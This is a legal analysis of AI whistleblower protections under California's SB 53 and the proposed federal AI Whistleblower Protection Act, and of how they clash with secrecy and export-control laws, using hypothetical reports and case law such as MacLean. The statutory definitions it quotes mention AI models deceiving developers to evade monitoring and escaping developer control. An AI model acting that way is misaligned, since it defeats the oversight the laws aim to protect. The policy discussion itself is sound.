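# AI whistleblower laws and federal limits on disclosing secret or export-controlled information

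## The whistleblower laws and the disclosure bans

Whistleblower laws protect people who report danger or wrongdoing at work. Secrecy and export laws forbid people to share certain information with anyone the government has not approved. An employee of an AI company who warns officials about a dangerous model may be subject to both. California and federal lawmakers have not expressly said whether whistleblower laws protect an employee whose report is itself illegal.

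In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. No general federal statute protected them either, since the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees and the laws for private workers generally deal with particular kinds of wrongdoing.

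The letter was a complaint about employers and their contracts, not about state secrets. The California statute and federal bill that followed are also mainly about employers and their contracts. But the government often keeps secrets about the dangers that employees may report under them. For example, the first catastrophic risk on California's list is a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

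### California's SB 53

The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Most of the law, formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, concerns what AI companies must publish or report about safety. Its whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code. The legal publisher FindLaw includes the main one, section 1107.1, in its edition of the code for January 1, 2026.

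The rules apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were xAI and OpenAI, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. That count is now most of a year old and may be outdated.

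Section 1107.1 protects a "covered employee", an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or takes them without authorization, and death, injury or property loss results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
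- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people have such responsibilities. LawAI points out that a broad reading of the definition covers anyone who works on information security, because they help keep the weights from being stolen. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only the part of the team that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work touches on AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. The rule does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

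A covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The employee may also report that the developer has violated the Act's transparency chapter, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or by failing to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. In either case, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, even if it proves mistaken.

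"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public in much the same form. LawAI objects that hardly anyone can estimate casualties from a new technology this precisely, and that the definition leaves out any cyberattack directed by a human, whatever its scale.

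Employees who are not "covered" still have protection under an older law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applies to any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for reports of SB 53 violations. So an accountant at a frontier developer could safely report a false safety statement, but has no clear protection for reporting a danger that doesn't involve a violation of law.

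Section 1107.1 permits a covered employee to report to the state Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The statute does not define "federal authority". Journalists and the public are not on the list. A covered employee may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

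Section 1107.1 bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for a protected report, and from making or enforcing a policy or contract that prevents one. In court, the employee must show that the report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. Judges may award attorney's fees and order temporary relief, and when deciding on relief they must consider whether the case will deter other employees from speaking up. LawAI puts the state's own penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer's breaches of the transparency rules.

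The Act's specific rules on secrecy cover disclosures by developers and the state. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The Attorney General may forward employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" risks to national security before doing so. The Attorney General must also keep information that poses such risks out of the yearly summary due from 2027. Employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. But the Act has no rule on what a covered employee should leave out of a report, or on what the Attorney General's staff should do with a file they have no clearance to read. On these questions it has only general clauses that defer to federal law and federal contracts, and the extent of that deference is open to dispute.

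### The federal bill

The proposal in Congress is much broader. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Its House counterpart is H.R. 3460. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any private employer. It has no computing threshold and no test of job duties, so a contractor who tests models for a ten-person start-up would have the same rights as a safety researcher at OpenAI.

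The bill, too, covers reports on two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that "substantial and specific danger" has been in federal whistleblower law for decades, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. As with SB 53, the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the report concerns one of the two subjects.

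The bill's definition of danger includes national security, while the definition in California's SB 53 covers only public health and safety. Theft by a foreign power is among the main things the bill would let people report. Compared with SB 53, the bill therefore covers more subjects where the evidence is likely to be secret.

Outside the company, a worker could report to "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any Member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, the worker could report to a supervisor or to anyone the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The bill also covers testimony and help with official investigations. Because the word "federal" does not appear before "regulatory or law enforcement agency", a state attorney general's office arguably qualifies. The bill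 does not name congressional aides. It protects "any lawful act" of reporting, a phrase that lawyers can read in more than one way.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under procedures that Congress wrote for airline employees and has since reused in other industries. These have the same two-stage burden of proof as SB 53. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury. The winner would get:

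- reinstatement with the same seniority;
- twice the back pay owed, with interest;
- compensatory damages, including legal costs;
- any other remedy that the Secretary or the court thinks appropriate.

No contract could waive these rights, and no arbitration agreement could stand in the way of a claim.

### Where the federal bill stands

None of this is law. The Senate referred S. 1792 to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day Sen. Grassley introduced it. His office later publicized a letter in which 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. In June 2026, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an unofficial tracking page on wtfvote.us, still listed the 2025 referral as the bill's latest action.

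By then, Grassley and his Democratic cosponsor, Chris Coons, had looked for another bill to attach their measure to. Congress passes a defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year, and members often add other measures to it because it nearly always becomes law. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 shows that the two senators submitted amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027. It was one of more than 200 amendments filed around that date. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which at this stage means only that the amendment is on file and a senator may call it up later.

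Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as "nearly identical" to the bill and as the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say it extends protection to contractors, but the bill's U.S. Senate text of May 2025 already does that.

Senate Democrats then blocked the defense bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News (2026), in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward a year-end package that would combine the defense bill with a stopgap to fund the government past December 11. Thune said the defense bill had come together well enough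 to pass if it were attached to other legislation, as Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. The text of a deal was not yet public that day, so it was not known whether the package would include the whistleblower language. If Congress does not enact that language before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, the bill and the amendment both lapse and the sponsors must start again.

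A rival text, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), also has a whistleblower provision, in section 113. It is a discussion draft from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

### Four bans on disclosure

Four overlapping bodies of federal law restrict what a whistleblower may disclose. Each defines what it covers differently, and those differences determine who is at risk.

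Officials decide what information is classified under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, and mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release could do to national security. To see it, a person ordinarily needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The criminal penalties come mainly from the Espionage Act of 1917, which is older than this system. The act's main section, 18 U.S.C. 793, covers information "relating to the national defense" and never uses the word "classified". Prosecutors use a document's classification as evidence that it falls in that category and that the recipient had no right to it. Section 793 has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

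Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified or marked it. The Atomic Energy Act, at 42 U.S.C. 2014(y), defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified or removed from the category.

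Export-controlled technology is often not secret in the ordinary sense. A company may use it daily and show it to any American. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control technical information needed to develop, produce or use listed civil and dual-use (both civilian and military) items. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) do the same for "technical data" on military items. Sending some of this information to certain countries or their nationals requires a license. Under both sets of rules, releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export, which the EAR calls a "deemed export".

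| Ban | Whom it binds | Forbidden act | State of mind | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National defense information, including most classified information (Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. 793(d) and (e)) | Anyone who has the information, with or without permission | Giving it to a person not entitled to receive it | Willful; for information not in the form of a document or object, also reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
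| Restricted Data (42 U.S.C. 2274) | Anyone who has the data, lawfully or not | Disclosing it to any person | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, or reason to believe that the data will have such a use | Life in prison with intent; 10 years and $50,000 with reason to believe |
| Restricted Data (42 U.S.C. 2277) | Present and former federal employees, service members, federal contractors, nuclear licensees, and the employees of those contractors and licensees | Communicating it to a person without authorization to receive it | Knowing communication, with knowledge or reason to believe both that the data is Restricted Data and that the recipient lacks authorization | $12,500 fine, no prison |
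| EAR technology (50 U.S.C. 4819) | Any person | Exporting it, or releasing it to a foreign person, without a required license | Willful for the crime; none for a civil penalty | Crime: 20 years and $1 million. Civil: $300,000 before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction if greater |
| ITAR technical data (22 U.S.C. 2778) | Any person | Exporting it, or releasing it to a foreign person, without State Department authorization | Willful for the crime; none for a civil penalty | Crime: 20 years and $1 million per violation. Civil: more than $1.2 million, or twice the value of the transaction if greater |

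The penalties under these bans do not match the sensitivity of the information very well. Nuclear weapon data is among the most sensitive information, yet an employee who sends it to a state official in good faith, with no reason to think that anyone will use it against the United States, falls outside section 2274. The employee faces at most a $12,500 fine under section 2277, and only if they have one of the listed ties to the government. The same employee could face 20 years in prison for willfully showing an unlicensed colleague a controlled industrial design. However, the Atomic Energy Act leaves other criminal laws in force, so prosecutors who wanted a prison sentence for the nuclear disclosure could try charging the employee under the Espionage Act.

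Criminal liability also differs from civil liability in requiring willfulness, which roughly means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. A whistleblower who had no idea that a file was under export control has not committed the crime, but the Commerce or State Department can seek a civil penalty without proving knowledge. Someone who knows that a disclosure is illegal acts willfully even if they make it to prevent a disaster.

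### What a whistleblower may want protection from

An employee about to send one of these files may want four different kinds of protection, and a statute can provide one without the others.

The most obvious purpose of a whistleblower law is to let employees who speak up keep their jobs. Protection against retaliation is the main thing that SB 53 provides and that the federal bill would provide. Because a rule against firing does little to protect an employee who cannot prove the employer's motive, both shift the burden of proof to the employer.

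An employer can also sue a whistleblower for breaching a confidentiality agreement or misusing trade secrets, and the cost of a defense may be a punishment even if the suit fails. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The federal bill offers less protection against such suits. It would void waivers of the rights and remedies it creates and forbid retaliation in the terms of employment or "post-employment", but it has no clause on liability for breach of contract. For trade secrets, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a separate federal law, already gives immunity for certain confidential reports to officials and lawyers.

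Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill grants that kind of immunity from prosecution and fines. Their duties apply to developers and employers, not federal prosecutors, so a grand jury could still indict a reinstated engineer for the email that led to the firing. Only immunity, a rule that removes liability for the disclosure itself, would prevent that.

An employee who works on classified projects holds a security clearance at the government's discretion. The agency that granted it can suspend or revoke it over a mishandled document without charging anyone with a crime. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court treated such decisions as a matter for the executive branch and held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review their merits. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill mentions clearances, so a worker could win reinstatement to a job but be legally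 barred from doing it without a clearance.

### Three invented reports

Three hypothetical cases show how the whistleblower laws and the disclosure bans interact. In each, an employee sends a report of a danger with a file attached. All three employees work in California for the same frontier developer, which also holds a contract with a federal agency. Each is a covered employee under SB 53 and reasonably believes that the danger is real. In each case, the file is controlled, the sender knows this, and no license or authorization covers the recipient. The cases don't show how common such files are in AI safety work.

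In Report A, an employee who tests models for dangerous abilities finds that a new one gives expert-level help with designing a nuclear weapon, and that managers plan to release it anyway. The employee sends the test outputs to the office of California's Attorney General. The outputs contain Restricted Data, which no one in that office is authorized to receive. The report is close to a model case under SB 53, because its subject comes first on the statute's list of catastrophic risks and the Attorney General comes first on its list of recipients. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, the report is a knowing communication to an unauthorized person. Section 2277 applies to the employee because the company is a federal contractor.

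Report B stays inside the company. An engineer concludes that a flaw in the company's custom AI chips would let a model escape its developer's control and do catastrophic damage. The engineer emails the manager in charge and attaches the chip design files, which are technology under the EAR. The manager is a foreign national without permanent residence in the United States, and the Commerce Department requires a license to release those files to a citizen of the manager's country. Both whistleblower texts list a supervisor as a proper recipient, but the EAR treat the email as an export to the manager's home country.

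In Report C, an employee with a security clearance learns from a classified document that a foreign intelligence service has stolen the weights of the company's best model. The employee believes the company is hiding the theft and gives the document to a Member of Congress's aide, who has no clearance. The theft fits the federal bill's definition of an AI security vulnerability almost word for word, but the bill lists Members and committees as recipients, not their staff. SB 53 fits less well. Theft of weights is not in itself one of its catastrophic risks, so the employee would have to connect the theft to one, or to a violation of SB 53's transparency chapter. The employee would also have to persuade a court that a congressional aide is "a federal authority". The Espionage Act applies to the handover whichever whistleblower law the employee invokes, and the employee could also lose their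 clearance, which the senders of the other two reports do not have.

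## The view that the federal bill protects only lawful disclosures

The federal bill would forbid employers from punishing a worker "because of any lawful act" of reporting. In all three invented reports, the sender breaks a secrecy or export law. If "lawful" has its ordinary meaning, the bill would let the company fire all three senders.

The bill's wording gives this view a good deal of support. In the U.S. Senate text, "lawful" comes before the whole list of protected conduct, so it limits reports to a supervisor as much as reports to Congress. The bill's reasonable-belief test covers a worker's mistakes about the employer's conduct, but there is no matching allowance for a worker who reasonably but wrongly believes that the report itself is legal. Judges also avoid readings that leave a word with no effect, and Congress could write "any act" if it wanted to protect illegal disclosures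 too.

Commentators have said little about the bill's phrase "lawful act." In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) write that the bill requires only that companies not retaliate against people who "lawfully disclose" wrongdoing to the government. They were explaining how little the bill would burden companies, not analyzing secrecy law, so the remark is weak evidence that the bill protects only lawful disclosures. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose many amendments, on matters from fines to visas, but no change to "lawful act." They would protect some workers who go public after official channels fail, but not if the disclosure involves classified information. They propose no rule for classified information that a worker sends to officials.

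The rival House draft from Rep. Obernolte's office is a little clearer. It repeats "any lawful act" and then adds "any other lawful disclosure" that the whistleblower law for federal employees covers. The word "other" implies that the drafters thought of the reports on the main list as lawful disclosures too. This draft would also protect fewer kinds of reports. Its definition of an AI violation includes only breaches of federal law, and the draft has no category for AI security vulnerabilities. It covers dangers to public health or safety only by referring to the federal employees' law.

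### Where the phrase comes from

Congress used similar words in 1986, when it strengthened the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The amended act protected employees for "lawful acts" done to further such a suit. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud. Advocate Magazine's *Protecting whistleblowers* quotes that act as forbidding discrimination "because of any lawful act done by the employee". The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 uses the same phrase for people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

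The bill most closely resembles the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. Both prohibit the same list of reprisals, including the word "blacklist", and have much the same list of permitted recipients of disclosures. The bill's drafters seem to have copied the phrase "any lawful act" along with these lists.

Sen. Grassley knows the phrase well. He led the 1986 revision of the False Claims Act, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, and Gitau and colleagues name him as an original author of the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower provision. When Congress reuses a phrase that courts have already interpreted, judges usually assume it intends the same meaning. But the earlier laws deal with fraud and money, where the secrets normally belong to a company, so their history is a poor guide to what Congress would want done about government secrets.

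### How courts have read "lawful"

Most disputes over the word "lawful" concern workers who took their employer's documents. The leading Sarbanes-Oxley case is the U.S. Department of Labor's *Vannoy v. Celanese Corporation* (2011). Matthew Vannoy helped run the expense reimbursement program at Celanese, a chemical company, and filed a claim with the Internal Revenue Service's reward program for whistleblowers. To support it, he accessed the company's computer system without authorization and emailed documents to his personal account, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2011). The files included coworkers' personal information.

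A Labor Department judge ruled for the company, but the department's Administrative Review Board reversed that decision. The board held that taking confidential information may be protected activity, depending on the circumstances, Ellis and Weimer report in *New SOX Decision by the U.S. Department of Labor's ARB Expands Whistleblower*. It sent the case back for a hearing on whether Vannoy's conduct was lawful within the meaning of the act. Judge Clement Kennington then found that copying and removing the documents was protected, was not unlawful and was not a valid reason to fire Vannoy, according to The Employment Law Group, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

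Judge T. S. Ellis was less forgiving in *JDS Uniphase Corp. v. Jennings* (2007), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. A company sued a former employee for breach of contract and for taking its property and trade secrets, and the employee relied on Sarbanes-Oxley as a defense. Ellis said the act does not give anyone a license to steal documents or break contracts. Cynthia Bashant, a federal judge in California, was more sympathetic to an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank, ruling that an employer's confidentiality agreement does not override federal whistleblower rights, according to Zuckerman Law, another firm that represents whistleblowers.

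The federal appeals court that covers California decided a more similar case, *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems*, in 2011. An employee of a defense contractor had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files for a False Claims Act suit, including a patent application under a government secrecy order. The judges upheld a ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. Because she had copied far more than she could justify, they did not decide whether a whistleblower can ever be excused for breaking such an agreement.

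New Jersey's courts, applying state law, have treated whether an employee can be fired for taking documents as a separate question from whether she can be prosecuted for it. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), the state's Supreme Court adopted a seven-factor test for employees who take documents to support a legal claim. The law firm Seyfarth says the test comes down to whether the employee acted reasonably in the circumstances. In *State v. Saavedra*, a grand jury indicted a school board employee who had taken original files, including students' medical and financial records, to support a whistleblower claim. An appeals court upheld the indictment in 2013 and refused to "categorically insulate" such employees from criminal theft charges, Seyfarth reports. The state's Supreme Court agreed in 2015.

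These rulings help a worker who has broken the employer's own rules. Whistleblower laws exist partly to override such rules, and the board in *Vannoy* pointed out that Congress had created reward programs to bring in confidential company information. The same reasoning doesn't extend easily to classified documents, Restricted Data or controlled technology, where the federal government imposes the ban and the employer cannot waive it. A judge could accept everything in *Vannoy* and still find that Reports A, B and C were not lawful acts.

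### Older laws that the bill does not mention

Courts are reluctant to find that a new statute has silently repealed an old one. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court held that when two statutes can coexist, judges must give effect to both unless Congress has clearly expressed a different intention. The bill does not mention the Espionage Act, the Atomic Energy Act or the export statutes, so under this rule a judge should not read it as permitting disclosures that those laws forbid.

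The rule against implied repeal has less force here than it may seem to. It is a good answer to the claim that the bill would give whistleblowers immunity from prosecution. But protecting a worker's job would not repeal any criminal law, because the government could still prosecute someone whom the company may not fire. Supporters of the narrow reading can reply that Congress would be unlikely to award double back pay to someone who committed a federal felony by disclosing information without saying so in the bill. That is a sensible guess about what Congress wants, but a weaker argument than the rule against implied repeal.

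Congress has directly addressed a version of this question for nuclear workers. Under 42 U.S.C. 5851, employers such as power plant operators and certain Energy Department contractors may not retaliate against employees who report violations of the Atomic Energy Act. Subsection (g) withdraws this protection from an employee who, without direction from the employer, "deliberately causes a violation" of that act. The same act bans giving Restricted Data to unauthorized people, so an engineer who knowingly does so seems to lose protection. The wording is not limited to workers who stage a safety violation in order to report it, though Congress may have had them in mind.

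Few AI companies are nuclear employers, so for most of their workers subsection (g) matters only as an analogy. It suggests that Congress would not want to protect an AI engineer who deliberately does something that would disqualify a nuclear engineer from protection. The analogy has a weakness, because Congress stated the exclusion explicitly in the nuclear law. It did so again in the airline law from which the bill takes its complaint procedures, 49 U.S.C. 42121. Subsection (d) of that law denies protection to airline workers who deliberately violate safety requirements. The bill adopts the procedures in subsection (b) but does not adopt subsection (d).

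### The case for a wider reading

A lawyer for the employee in Report C would probably start with the bill's list of recipients. It names the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress, all of whom the country trusts to deal with threats to its security. The bill also covers dangers to "national security" and lapses that could let "a foreign entity" steal advanced AI. The government classifies much of what it knows about foreign spies. The lawyer would argue that if the bill excludes every worker whose evidence is classified, it excludes some of the people with the best evidence of the problems Congress wants reported.

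The lawyer would still have to explain the purpose of the word "lawful". It might describe how a worker obtains the information and passes it on. On this reading, the bill would not protect someone who breaks into an office or bribes a colleague, but it would protect a worker who obtained a document honestly and took it to a listed recipient, whatever the document contained. The word would then have some effect, even if it does not exclude disclosures merely because they are illegal.

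The lawyer could add that Congress has explicitly excluded classified information in another statute. For employees of intelligence agencies, 50 U.S.C. 3234 protects certain "lawful" disclosures, and one of its clauses also requires that the employee not unlawfully disclose information that an executive order keeps classified. If "lawful" alone excluded classified information, Congress would not have needed that condition. The federal bill has no such condition.

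But the argument from purpose claims too much, because the bill would still help national security if it excluded classified evidence. Someone can report an unlocked server room, a stolen password or an ignored alarm without revealing anything classified, and the bill would protect that report on either reading. The suggested meaning of "lawful" is also difficult to reconcile with the Espionage Act. An employee with a clearance may have obtained a classified document properly, but giving it to the wrong person is a crime. That is the same act of "providing information" that the bill would have to protect, so it is hard to call the act lawful.

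The law for federal employees, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8), gives some support to the wider reading. Much like the bill, it protects disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but it does not require them to be "lawful". It has two narrower exceptions, for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and for information that an executive order specifically requires to be kept secret for national defense or foreign affairs. The Supreme Court interpreted the first exception in the case of an air marshal who had told a reporter about a security lapse.

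### The air marshal's case

Robert MacLean became a federal air marshal in 2001. In July 2003 the Department of Homeland Security issued a confidential advisory that al Qaeda might try to hijack aircraft by the end of the summer. A few days later the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the marshals, sent MacLean a text message canceling all overnight missions from Las Vegas, where he worked, until early August. He thought this was dangerous, and also illegal because federal law required a marshal on every flight that "presents high security risks", according to the law firm Proskauer's case summary, *Dep’t of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015).

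A supervisor told MacLean that the agency was canceling the missions to save money. MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter, who published the story. Members of Congress objected, and the TSA reversed the decision within a day. The agency learned that MacLean was the source only after he appeared on television in disguise in 2004 to criticize the marshals' dress code and colleagues recognized his voice. The TSA fired him in 2006 for disclosing "sensitive security information", a category protected by its regulations but separate from classified information.

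The board that hears federal employees' appeals upheld the firing, but a federal appeals court overturned the board's decision. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion closely follows MacLean's brief, according to SCOTUSblog's *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute* (2015).

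The government first argued that the TSA's regulations were "law", so the disclosure was specifically prohibited by law. Roberts disagreed because Congress had protected reports of a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation" but had made an exception only for disclosures prohibited "by law". The difference looked deliberate, especially since the two phrases were so close together. He added that if regulations counted as law, an agency could defeat the whistleblower statute by writing a regulation against disclosure.

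The government then pointed to the statute behind the regulations, which required the TSA to prohibit the disclosure of information if the agency decided that its release would harm transportation security. The U.S. Supreme Court majority held that this statute did not itself prohibit anything MacLean had done. The majority reasoned that the statute gave the TSA substantial discretion over what to keep secret, so the prohibition came from the agency's regulations.

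Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, according to Willamette Law Online's *Dept. of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). She agreed that a regulation alone was not "law", but argued that Congress had itself prohibited disclosure by ordering the TSA to forbid the release of harmful information, leaving the agency only to identify that information.

The government also warned that a win for MacLean would endanger the public, because secrecy would depend on the judgment of each of the TSA's roughly 60,000 employees. Roberts took the concern seriously but said it was for Congress or the President to address. The President could, for example, keep such information secret by executive order.

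This reasoning would not protect the senders of two of the invented reports, even if they were federal employees claiming under section 2302(b)(8)(A), the provision in MacLean's case. The document in Report C is secret under an executive order, so it falls under the second exception. The test outputs in Report A contain Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act itself, not just a regulation, forbids the employee to pass them on. The remaining case is Report B, the chip designs that an engineer emailed to a foreign manager.

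### A whistleblower who breaks the export rules

The export case resembles MacLean's because the details are in an agency's regulations. The Commerce Department has wide discretion to decide which technology needs a license and for which countries. A federal employee who broke the EAR to report a danger could therefore argue that only a regulation had prohibited the disclosure. The government would have a better reply than it had against MacLean, because 50 U.S.C. 4819 makes it unlawful to violate the export statute or any regulation issued under it, so Congress has itself forbidden breaches of the EAR. The employee would answer that this general ban does not "specifically" prohibit the release of any particular technology. After *MacLean*, a court could reasonably rule either way.

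The engineer in Report B would find it harder to claim protection under the AI bill than under the law for federal employees. A federal employee's illegal disclosure loses protection only if it falls within an exception, and *MacLean* keeps one of those exceptions narrow. The AI bill protects an act only if it is lawful. An email that breaks a binding regulation is unlawful in the ordinary sense, and section 4819 uses that word for it.

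Comparing the bill with the federal employees' law helps the employer more than the engineer. The federal employees' law lists a rule or regulation separately from a law, while the bill covers any violation of "Federal law, including rules and regulations", which treats regulations as part of federal law. This wording undermines the argument from contrast that the engineer might borrow from Roberts, which is that the bill mentions "rules and regulations" when it defines an AI violation but not when it requires a lawful act.

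The Obernolte draft leads to much the same result, but less directly. Because it refers to the federal employees' law, the engineer could cite *MacLean* to argue that that law protects the email. But the draft protects only a "lawful disclosure" under that law, so the engineer would still have to show that the email was lawful.

A sympathetic judge might protect an engineer who did not know that the manager was a foreign national. The release would still be a civil violation of the EAR. But *Vannoy* gives some support for considering the circumstances before calling a worker's act unlawful, and an innocent mistake about a colleague's nationality is much easier to excuse than a deliberate leak. The engineer in Report B has no such excuse, and could have described the flaw without attaching the designs.

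### Report C under each reading

Suppose Congress has passed the bill as written, and the company in Report C learns about the handover and fires the employee. The employee complains to the Department of Labor and must first show that a protected act contributed to the firing.

If the bill protects only lawful disclosures, a whistleblower's claim based on handing over the document fails. The company would cite section 793(d) of the Espionage Act, which applies even to people who lawfully have a document and makes no exception for exposing a cover-up.

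The company also would not have to wait for an indictment or a conviction. The department would decide whether the act was lawful by the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not." The employee could therefore lose the case over a crime that no prosecutor has charged or could prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

On the wider reading, the handover could count as a lawful act because the employee obtained the document properly and took it to Congress. The company would then object that the bill lists Members and committees, not aides. The employee could cite *Gravel v. United States* (1972), in which the Supreme Court treated a senator and an aide as one person under the Constitution's protection of legislative work, because Members cannot do their jobs without staff. The analogy is reasonable, but *Gravel* concerned protecting Congress from prosecutors and courts, not who may receive secrets.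 If the employee had given the document to the Member in person, only the dispute over "lawful" would remain.

If the employee won on both points, the company would have to reinstate them with double back pay, but the employee could still face prosecution and lose their security clearance.

The narrow reading is more likely to prevail in Report C. The employee's best arguments are about what Congress would want to hear, while the company can point to the word "lawful" and to a criminal statute that forbids handing over the document. The employee would have a better claim if they had first warned a manager who had the right clearance and needed to know about the theft, because that warning would be lawful on either reading. If the warning contributed to the firing, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee over the document alone.

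## The view that federal law overrides California's protection

The company in Report A would argue that the Atomic Energy Act overrides California's protection whenever a report contains Restricted Data. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. The dispute over the word "lawful" would not help the company, because it concerns a federal bill that has not become law. SB 53 is law, and its section 1107.1 protects a covered employee "for disclosing" information to the state Attorney General without requiring the disclosure to be lawful.

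Congress can preempt state law expressly, and some members want to do so for AI. The secrecy laws have no clause about state whistleblower statutes, so the company would have to rely on implied preemption. Courts find it in three situations:

- nobody could obey both the state law and the federal law (impossibility);
- the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve;
- federal law occupies a whole field and leaves no room for state law, even where the two agree.

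Judges usually presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law on subjects that states have traditionally governed, such as employment. They are less willing to do so on subjects that the federal government has long regulated. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), for example, the Supreme Court did not apply the presumption to Washington State's rules for oil tankers. So the employee would describe section 1107.1 as an employment law, and the company would call it a law about nuclear secrets.

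### Obeying both laws

It is hard to prove that obeying both federal law and SB 53 is impossible. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the employee to pass on the test outputs, and SB 53 forbids the company to punish the employee for a report. The company can obey both laws by not punishing the employee. Because SB 53 allows reports but does not require them, the employee can also obey both by describing the danger without sharing the data.

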